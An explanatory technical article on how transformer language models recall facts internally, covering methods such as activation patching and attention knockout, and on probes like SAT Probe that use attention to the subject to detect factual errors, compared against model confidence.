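# Detecting factual errors from failures in how language models recall facts

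## What happens inside a language model when it completes a factual sentence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. During training it learns many facts, which are stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a model that has learned enough about the French actress continues with "French" without looking the answer up in a document.

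A model that has not learned enough to recall a fact still completes the sentence. Its computation always ends in a list of probabilities that add up to one, so some word always ranks highest, and a wrong word reads just as smoothly as a right one. Small models often produce wrong words. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly completed 48% of 919 prompts about people's mother tongues.

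Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how language models recall facts correctly. When a model completes a sentence about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, early layers add facts about the subject (Danielle Darrieux) to the representation of her name, information about the relation (mother tongue) reaches the end of the prompt, and later layers pick out the attribute (French). If errors come from a breakdown in one of these steps, the breakdown may be measurable. Anyone who runs an open model can record every intermediate value it computes, and these values might reveal a wrong answer before anyone checks it.

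Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a question as a set of constraints, test whether a completion meets each one, and count the completion as a factual error if it fails any test. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints. The Darrieux prompt has one, and the tokens of her name are called its constraint tokens. For prompts that ask for one fact, the test only compares the start of the completion with a reference answer, so it counts a correct answer in unexpected wording as an error. Many papers call factual errors hallucinations, a broader term that also covers invented people and events.

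### From the prompt to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and the largest GPT-2 has 48.

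Each layer makes two additions to the vector. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which leaves out some rescaling steps:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running vector at a position is called its representation, or the residual stream. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus all the updates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. Without this property, it would make little sense to ask which component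 caused an error.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Danielle" therefore cannot contain anything from "Darrieux". The last token of the name, called the last-subject position, is the first place where the whole name is available. Information gathered there can affect the answer only if attention moves it to "is", the prediction position.

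The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

The MLP multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought it in. According to Barez and colleagues, attention usually moves information around the prompt, while MLPs often retrieve facts.

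After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at every position in the prompt by an "unembedding" matrix, which produces one score per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the probabilities at the prediction position affect the answer.

Newer models compute $a$ and $m$ differently, but each layer still adds both to the running vector. Llama 3 shares some attention components between heads, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts".

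### Attention weight and attention contribution

Attention in each layer consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-2 7B. For a given position, a head computes one number for each position up to and including that one. These numbers are the attention weights. None is negative, and they add up to one. Separately, the head transforms the vector at each of those positions into the content it could move. What it actually adds to position $i$ from position $j$ is the product:

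$$a_{i,j}^{\ell,h} = A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}\,\big(x_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\big)\,W_O^{\ell,h}$$

$A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight of head $h$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned matrices. The vector on the left is the attention contribution. Summing it over all heads and positions $j$ gives the update $a_i^{\ell}$.

A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute much less than a token with a small one. Suppose a head at "is" gives weight 0.9 to "The" and 0.1 to "Darrieux", and vectors have only two entries. Let the transformed content be (0.1, 0) for "The" and (3, 4) for "Darrieux". The contribution from "The" is then 0.9 × (0.1, 0) = (0.09, 0), with length 0.09. The contribution from "Darrieux" is 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. This is more than five times the length of the contribution from "The", although "Darrieux" has only a ninth of the weight.

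This happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both quantities in BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in masked words. BERT gives very large weights to the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, but those tokens contribute little because the content behind them is small. The rank correlation between weight and content size was −0.69 for separators. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so a large weight on an ordinary word indicated almost nothing about how much content there was to move. BERT does not predict the next word and the experiment did not test factual recall, but the arithmetic is the same in any transformer. "The model paid little attention to the subject" can therefore describe two different measurements, and a detector could use either.

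### Tools for reading and changing the computation

The logit lens turns a vector from an intermediate layer into a list of words by applying the unembedding step, which a model normally needs only after the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough readout. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, which used it to track GPT-2's guesses through a passage of text. After "an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", before the model produced the correct "oregressive". Applying the lens to a subject's name can reveal associated words. When Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback".

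The readout shows only part of what the model computes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network, and proposed a learned correction for each layer. Because that correction is trained to match the model's final output, it can hide intermediate steps. In 2026 Anthropic described a Jacobian lens, which finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce a given word at some later point. It is also noisy in early layers, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it worked best between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the network. A word's absence from any of these readouts is weak evidence that the model has not stored the fact, because later layers can depend on information that never ranks near the top of the list.

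Researchers can block attention between two positions to test whether a prediction depends on information passing directly between them. Before the head computes its weights, they set the score for that pair of positions to minus infinity, which forces the weight to zero. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They block several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall means that the prediction depended on that direct transfer at those layers. A small fall is harder to interpret, since in a longer prompt the information may travel through a third position.

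Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model is run on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the vector at "Tower" is saved from some layer. The model is then run on a sentence about where the Colosseum is, with the saved vector in place of the original. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this to overwriting values with zeros, because a swap between matched prompts changes only the landmark, while zeros also wipe out unrelated information, such as the fact that the sentence is in English.

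Copying values from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original values are necessary to keep it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, breaking one does not reveal its role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when a researcher disables the main ones, and they cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations.

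A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability. To build an error detector, a researcher records these values for many prompts, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the weights to the labels. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. A detector can still rely on any dependable correlate of error, whatever its origin, but the claim that a particular recall step failed needs support from blocking or patching. A probe that is flexible enough can also fit noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

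### Scoring a detector against the model's own confidence

A detector scores each answer, and correct answers are meant to get high scores. The standard measure of a detector's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in all but one pair (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

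AUROC is a better measure of an error detector than accuracy when errors are very common or very rare. Llama-2 7B gave the right founding year for only 13% of the football teams that Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked about. A rule that calls every answer wrong would be accurate 87% of the time on those prompts, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

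AUROC measures only how well the model's confidence ranks its answers. How far anyone can trust the top-ranked answers also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. In the same experiments, ranking the football answers by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.81, but 60% of the answers in the most confident fifth were wrong. For questions about film directors, which the model answered correctly 58% of the time, the AUROC was 0.90 and only 4% of the most confident fifth were wrong.

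Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to its own answer. It is the baseline for every internal detector because the model already computes it, and using it requires no labelled examples or access to the hidden layers. A probe that only matches confidence adds complexity without improving the ranking, unless the two make different mistakes and work better when combined.

Confidence is often a strong baseline. For Llama-2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on the mother-tongue prompts, where the model was wrong about half the time. On citizenship prompts, its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, and only 0.58 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The wording of prompts like "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from" may be part of the reason, because next-token probability reflects which phrasing is likely as well as which country is right.

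## How does the model get from the subject to the right attribute?

A detector can improve on confidence only by detecting a failure that occurs before the model computes its final probabilities. To find such failures, researchers need to know where a model represents a fact while processing a prompt, and which components carry it to the answer. They have worked this out mostly in small open models, with short English prompts that the models complete correctly.

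Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to answer this question in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run, the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, which removed much of the model's information about the subject. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became more likely again, the restored vector carried information the answer depended on.

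The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last-subject position, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention updates separately. At the last-subject position, MLP updates recovered up to 6.6 points and attention updates only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prediction position, in later layers. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers add stored properties of the subject to its vector, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The experiment showed where the information is, but not how the model picks one property out of many.

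### One fact, step by step

Geva and colleagues filled that gap with a three-step account. In one of their examples, GPT-2 completes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

Enrichment happens at the last position of the subject, "Music". Attention brings in "Beats" from the position before it, and the MLPs then add words connected with the company. At layer 20, one large component of the MLP update promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", among others. The model adds many associations at once because the computation at "Music" can't use the word "owned", which comes later in the prompt.

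Information about the relation, "owned", moves to the prediction position, "by". Geva and colleagues used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an internal value, to estimate how much the final answer depended on each position at each layer. The vector at "owned" mattered in the first few layers and then lost its influence, apparently because its information had already reached the prediction position.

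**Extraction** happens in later layers. Attention heads at "by", where the model needs its answer, read the vector at "Music" and add a vector that favours "Apple" over the other words connected with the company.

### The evidence for each step

Geva and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for experiments on editing a model's facts. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model had completed correctly. A completion counted as correct if its first token was right, so "Wash" counted for "Washington".

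Blocking attention from the prediction position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the prediction position before information about the subject. The last subject token mattered most, since the model usually kept its answer when the prediction position could attend to that token but to no other subject token.

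Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the first position of the prompt, not from blocking the subject itself. Both models depend heavily on that position, whatever token is there, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the models could still attend to the first position, blocking the subject cut the probability by up to 40%. The correction was proportionally larger for the relation in GPT-J, where the effect of blocking layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. A detector that adds up attention to the subject will include this first-position effect whenever the prompt begins with the subject.

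Newer models also carry the relation to the prediction position. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on what each attention head adds just before the model writes the answer. In four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probes picked the correct relation from five candidates about 90% of the time. When the probes could use only what the heads brought from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

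#### What the subject's vector contains

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues defined an attributes rate. They collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject, removed common words and very short tokens, and kept the remaining tokens, about 1,100 per subject, as candidate attributes. They then applied the logit lens to the vector at a given position and layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 that appear among the candidates.

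At the last-subject position, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions Geva and colleagues tested. The rate was much lower in the tokens' starting vectors. The best token in a subject's name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, and the average of the name's starting vectors had a rate of 4.1% and 11.5%. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise, but Geva and colleagues point out that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

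The attributes rate measures association with a subject, which is looser than knowledge of it. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top words at layer 40 included the Oilers and the Canucks, for whom he played, but also the Leafs and the Islanders, for whom he did not. A high rate shows that the model has retrieved a lot of information related to the subject, but the requested attribute may be missing, or the model may be unable to distinguish it from similar wrong ones.

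To find which components load attributes into the subject's representation, Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP or attention updates at the last-subject position in GPT-2, ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Results for GPT-J were similar. These MLPs are in earlier layers than the middle ones Meng and colleagues had emphasised, so the stored associations seem to be spread over a wide range of layers.

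#### How the requested attribute gets out

To study the last step, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each layer's attention update at the prediction position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top word matched the model's eventual answer. Attention updates produced at least one such event in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 and 76.7% for GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP updates. Attention therefore does most, but not all, of the extraction.

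Extraction events depended on both the subject and the relation. Blocking the prediction position from reading the subject tokens lowered the share of GPT-2 prompts with an extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking the other tokens lowered it to 31.5%. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since giving later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vectors reduced extraction by up to half. Using early versions of the other tokens' vectors reduced it less, because most of their useful processing happens in the first layer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a consistent result in GPT-2 small, where the first-layer MLP at the end of the prompt is sensitive to which relation the prompt expresses, while attention in layer 9 responds mainly to the subject.

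Attention does more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's vector. At extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of about 50,000 tokens, in the logit-lens readout of the subject, but first in the attention update. Some heads store part of the fact in their own parameters. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose learned matrices by themselves link a token of the subject to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". A fact can therefore be stored partly in the MLPs and partly in the heads that read their output, which makes it harder to tell which failed when the answer is wrong.

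Checking for an extraction event would be a poor way to detect errors by itself. About 32% of GPT-2's correct answers had no extraction event in attention, so treating its absence as an error would raise many false alarms. Its presence would not guarantee a correct answer either, because the test compares the update with the model's own prediction. A model that extracts "Google" and then answers "Google" would pass even if that answer were wrong.

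### An answer as a sum of pushes

In the three-step account, the prediction position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes a less selective process, in which several components each raise the scores of a whole set of words, most of them wrong, and the right answer is the word with the largest total. The study used the open model Pythia-2.8b and 106 prompts covering ten relations.

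Because each layer only adds to the running vector, a word's final score, called its logit, is a sum of contributions too. If $u_w$ is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to word $w$, and $N$ is the prediction position, then, leaving out rescaling:

$$\text{logit}(w) = x_N^{0}\cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell,h,j} a_{N,j}^{\ell,h}\cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell} m_N^{\ell}\cdot u_w$$

Each term in the middle sum is one head's push for $w$ using the information it brings from one token. Adding up a head's pushes separately for the subject tokens and the relation tokens shows how much of its support for the answer comes from each. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if its average push for the correct attribute is more than ten times as large from the subject as from the relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and a mixed head falls in between. They acknowledge that the cut-off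 is somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads raise the scores of attributes connected with the subject, often even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it happens on prompts that the model answers correctly. Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers to the question, such as a long list of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and favour the correct attribute. The MLPs at the prediction position behave much like relation heads.

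Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, after the researchers excluded a few components that lowered that logit. So more than half of the correct answer's logit came from components that would raise the logit of a wrong answer of the same type about as much.

Competing answers appear in the model's output. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Italy" gets support both for being a country and for its connection to the Colosseum, while "Albania" is a country with no connection to the building and "Rome" is closely connected to it but is not a country.

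The following numbers are invented, but they show how the sum works with "Spain" as the rival country.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The subject heads alone would make "Rome" the top prediction, while the relation heads alone or the MLPs alone would make it "Spain". Combined, the three components make "Italy" the top prediction. If "Rome", "Spain" and "Italy" were the only words in the vocabulary, softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 89%.

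Suppose a subject head misfires more strongly, so that the subject heads add 6.0 to the score for "Rome" instead of 2.5. "Rome" then totals 7.0 and beats "Italy", although the model has still loaded the right country and "Italy" still scores 6.5. The relation heads can also cause an error by adding too much to a wrong answer. If they add 5.0 to "Spain" instead of 2.2, "Spain" beats "Italy" by 6.7 to 6.5. The model can also make an error because it recalls little about the subject. If the subject heads add only 0.2 to "Italy" and the mixed heads only 0.6, "Italy" falls to 3.8 and "Spain" wins with its original 3.9.

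A detector that flags weak contributions from the subject would catch only the last of these errors. When "Rome" ranks first, the subject contributes more to that answer than it did to the correct one, and when "Spain" ranks first because of the relation heads, the subject's contribution is unchanged. Catching all three errors would require comparing the support for the top-ranked word with the support for other candidates, which the final probabilities already partly reflect.

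This experiment can't show how often real errors take any of these forms. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the correct attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, and it usually came first. Geva and colleagues used only correct completions, as did most later studies of the mechanism. A component necessary for right answers may work just as well when the model is wrong. To link an error to a failed step, researchers also have to measure that step on wrong answers, as those who sort errors by stage do.

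### Does the relation decide what gets read?

In both accounts, early layers enrich the subject and later heads read it, but the accounts differ on what the relation does. Geva and colleagues describe it as a query that determines which attribute is extracted. Chughtai and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question in an interpretable way and found only a handful, all related to countries. In their account, most of the selection happens when the model adds together separate contributions to the output.

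More recent evidence suggests that the relation plays a larger part in how attention heads read from the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation affected which heads attended to the last-subject position much more than changing the year did. The researchers then picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what those heads carried from the subject to the prediction position. This changed 52% to 67% of the previously correct answers. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed 8% to 12%.

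These findings can both be true. Niwa and colleagues used larger models and put five solved examples before each question, which may make the relation clearer. A head that attends to the subject only for certain relations can also still promote several attributes at once, with the sum of contributions determining the final choice. Either account is a problem for a detector built on a fixed set of heads, because heads that carry the answer to a question about a person's employer may contribute little to a question about their birthplace, and their low attention would then look like a failure. In Pythia-2.8b, cutting off the subject heads' direct effect on the output raised the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) by 17% on prompts about sports and by 250% on prompts about the country a landmark is in.

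Some information about the subject also reaches the prediction position indirectly, through the relation tokens. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "soccer" after the same prompt about David Beckham, while attending only to the words of the relation. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports regardless of the player. Earlier layers had evidently copied facts about the player to the position of the word "sport". Measuring only the direct flow from the name to the prediction position would miss this route and could make a well-supported answer look weakly supported.

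Extra conditions in the prompt can also take two routes. In the prompts of Niwa and colleagues, the year is a constraint. Part of its effect came through the subject, since the vector at "Ronaldo" was already different for 2010 and 2020, and part came from the prediction position reading the year directly. Together the two routes gave 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, depending on the model, and the remainder required other positions to read the year too. The subject route accounted for 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for questions about what position someone held, but 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. A detector that uses only the subject's vector would therefore have much less of the information that determines the model's answer when the question is about a footballer's team than when it is about a politician's office.

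### Do other models use the same components?

A detector also has to read a particular layer, and the best layer varies even between prompts in the same model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's vectors after a given layer so that later layers could not enrich them further. Using 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts per model, they looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average, that was after about five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight of the 36 in Qwen3 8B, but for some prompts it was as late as layer 15 or 20. A probe that reads layer 5 would examine those subjects before enrichment had finished.

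Waiting until enrichment has finished only partly solves the problem. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished vector but replaced all earlier values at the subject's position with those from a different subject. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. Tokens after the subject must therefore have taken useful information from it at earlier layers, which a detector using only the finished vector would miss.

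Models can also often load the same fact through a second set of layers. In 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen, Hochman and colleagues found a second set that could produce the same attribute. It usually ended much deeper in the network. They forced the model to use these layers by replacing the subject's vectors elsewhere, and it is unclear whether the model uses them in ordinary runs. If it does, a weak signal in the usual layers might not cause an error, because deeper layers could make up for it.

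*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison across model families, covering 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers repeated Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore test on each model, using 100 facts that it recalled correctly. In GPT and most Llama models, early MLPs at the last-subject position contributed most to restoring the answer, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect, and in several of them its effect was larger than that of the MLPs.

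Their other tests complicate this result. In one, they kept the restored vector but put the noisy version of a single component back in. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 84% of the recovered effect when that component was the most influential MLP layer, but only 8% when it was the most influential attention layer. Choe and colleagues argue that this test understates the role of attention, because information can get around one blocked attention layer by other routes. When they instead zeroed updates for five layers at a time, removing early attention in Qwen substantially lowered a version of the attributes rate that also accepts near-synonyms. There is good evidence that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2, but it does not show that Qwen can do without its MLPs.

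Early attention might matter only because it assembles a name from its tokens before the MLPs look anything up. Qwen would then store its facts in the same place as other models but depend more on the assembly. Choe and colleagues tested a related idea by repeating the experiment with single-token subjects, which need no assembly, and the difference between the families remained. They also compared the size of the MLPs, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary, but none of these explained the difference. The pattern also doesn't reliably follow model family. Llama-3.2-3B lost more when they removed early attention, and GPT-2 Large showed a sizeable attention effect in the noise test.

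These differences matter most for a detector that reads only one kind of update. A detector tuned to the early MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B may miss much of the enrichment in a Qwen model. Reading the whole vector at the last-subject position is safer, because attention and MLPs both add to it. The builder would still have to choose the layer again for each model and fit the detector to that model's right and wrong answers.

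## Does weak attention to the subject predict a wrong answer?

The builder of a detector can measure many layers and components and use labelled examples to determine which matter, rather than picking one in advance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with attention. Their detector, SAT Probe, uses only the attention weights from the prediction position to the subject, in every head and layer of the model.

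In the Llama-2 models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested, weak attention to the subject's name went with errors, though they note that one could have guessed the opposite beforehand. The heads that carry facts from the name to the prediction position may attend to the name less when there is little to carry. Attention detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on a few relations, but worse on most.

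### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write a question as a list of pairs, $(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)$. Each $C_k$ is a string of constraint tokens, and each $V_k$ is a verifier that returns 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is an error if any verifier returns 0, and the separate results show which constraints the model missed. If a model answers the request for a Hemingway book from 1923 to 1939 with *The Old Man and the Sea*, which came out in 1952, the author verifier returns 1 and the date verifier returns 0.

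Thinking about constraints also suggests two reasons why some questions are harder than others. The first is that the subject may be less popular. The researchers approximated popularity by the number of site links on the subject's Wikidata page, which is at least 90 for Michael Jordan and at most 10 for the basketball player Gur Shelef. The models were more accurate about popular players, and larger models did better than smaller ones on less popular players. The second reason is that few answers may satisfy the question. When asked for a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another, the models did worse if few such words exist.

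The experiments used ten datasets with about 44,000 prompts. Most prompts ask for one fact: the birth years of 13,631 basketball players, the directors of 12,197 films, the founding years of 8,825 football teams and the performers of 2,813 songs. Another 2,633 prompts come from CounterFact and ask about mother tongues, citizenship and headquarters locations. Prompts in the remaining three datasets have two constraints each, and ask for books by a given author from a given period, Nobel laureates born in a given city, or words with given first and last letters. The researchers left out very obscure subjects, such as players with fewer than five site links, so the results don't cover the subjects a model is least likely to know about.

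For books and laureates, the verifier searched Wikidata for the model's answer and then asked GPT-3.5 whether the entry matched each constraint. Some of the reported success rates contradict each other. Llama-2 7B reportedly satisfied both constraints on 12% of the Nobel prompts but the birthplace constraint on only 6%, which is impossible because any answer that satisfies both also satisfies the birthplace constraint. The two-constraint results therefore deserve more caution than the others.

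### Turning attention into a prediction

Before building the detector, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured attention to the player's name in each birth-year question. They added up the lengths of the attention contributions from the name over all layers and grouped the questions by this total. Accuracy was higher in the groups with larger totals. They also compared models of different sizes on the same questions. When both models attended strongly to the name, relative to other questions, both were usually right. When the larger model attended more strongly than the smaller one, often only the larger model was right.

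SAT Probe itself uses attention weights instead of contributions. For each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, it takes the weight from the prediction position $N$ to every constraint token, and keeps the largest:

$$A_{N,C}^{\ell,h} = \max_{c \in C} A_{N,c}^{\ell,h}$$

Keeping the largest attention weight among a name's tokens helps when the last token is not the most informative one. The last token usually receives a lot of attention, as the earlier work on recall would suggest. But for the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama-2 7B attended very little to "Jr." and most to "Oubre". A probe that used only the last token's weight would make it seem that the model had attended little to his name.

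This gives one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Llama-2 7B (32 layers of 32 heads) and 5,120 for Llama-2 70B (80 layers of 64 heads). Yuksekgonul and colleagues rescaled each number to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the training prompts. They then fitted a linear probe by logistic regression:

$$\hat{P}(V = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_{\ell,h} w^{\ell,h} z^{\ell,h}$$

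Here $z^{\ell,h}$ is the rescaled attention weight for one head, and training sets the coefficients $w^{\ell,h}$ and the constant $b$.

Thousands of coefficients could easily fit noise in a dataset of a few hundred prompts. To prevent this, the researchers used L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A head that barely improves the predictions gets a coefficient of zero, so the probe uses only a subset of heads. They fitted the probe on one part of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

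The following example has only two heads, and all its numbers are invented.

| Attention weight to | "Kelly" | "Oubre" | "Jr." | Largest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Head 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −1.0 |

We calculated the rescaled values by assuming that, over the training prompts, the largest weight averages 0.20 for head 1 (standard deviation 0.10) and 0.15 for head 2 (standard deviation 0.05). Suppose the probe has learned coefficients of 1.5 for head 1 and 0.5 for head 2, and a constant of −0.4. Then $s$ = 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0.4 = 0.6, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 65%. If the same probe used only the weights on "Jr.", the rescaled values would be −1.8 and −2.8, $s$ would be −4.5, and the predicted chance would be 1%.

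For a question with several constraints, SAT Probe makes a separate prediction for each one and multiplies them:

$$\hat{P}(\text{all satisfied}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \hat{P}(V_k = 1)$$

If the predicted chance is 0.8 that a book has the right author and 0.5 that it has the right date, the overall prediction is their product, 0.4. Multiplying is exact only if the two failures are independent given the attention weights, and here they often weren't. For example, when the Wikidata search found no book with the title the model gave, the answer failed both tests. With chances of 0.8 and 0.5, the true chance of passing both could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. AUROC is less affected because it depends only on how the answers rank.

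### How the probe compares with confidence

The table gives AUROCs for the one-fact questions. The combined predictor uses the attention features plus confidence as one more input.

| Relation | 7B: confidence | 7B: SAT Probe | 7B: combined | 70B: confidence | 70B: SAT Probe | 70B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year (basketball players) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
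| Founding year (football teams) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Director (films) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Performer (songs) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Headquarters location | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

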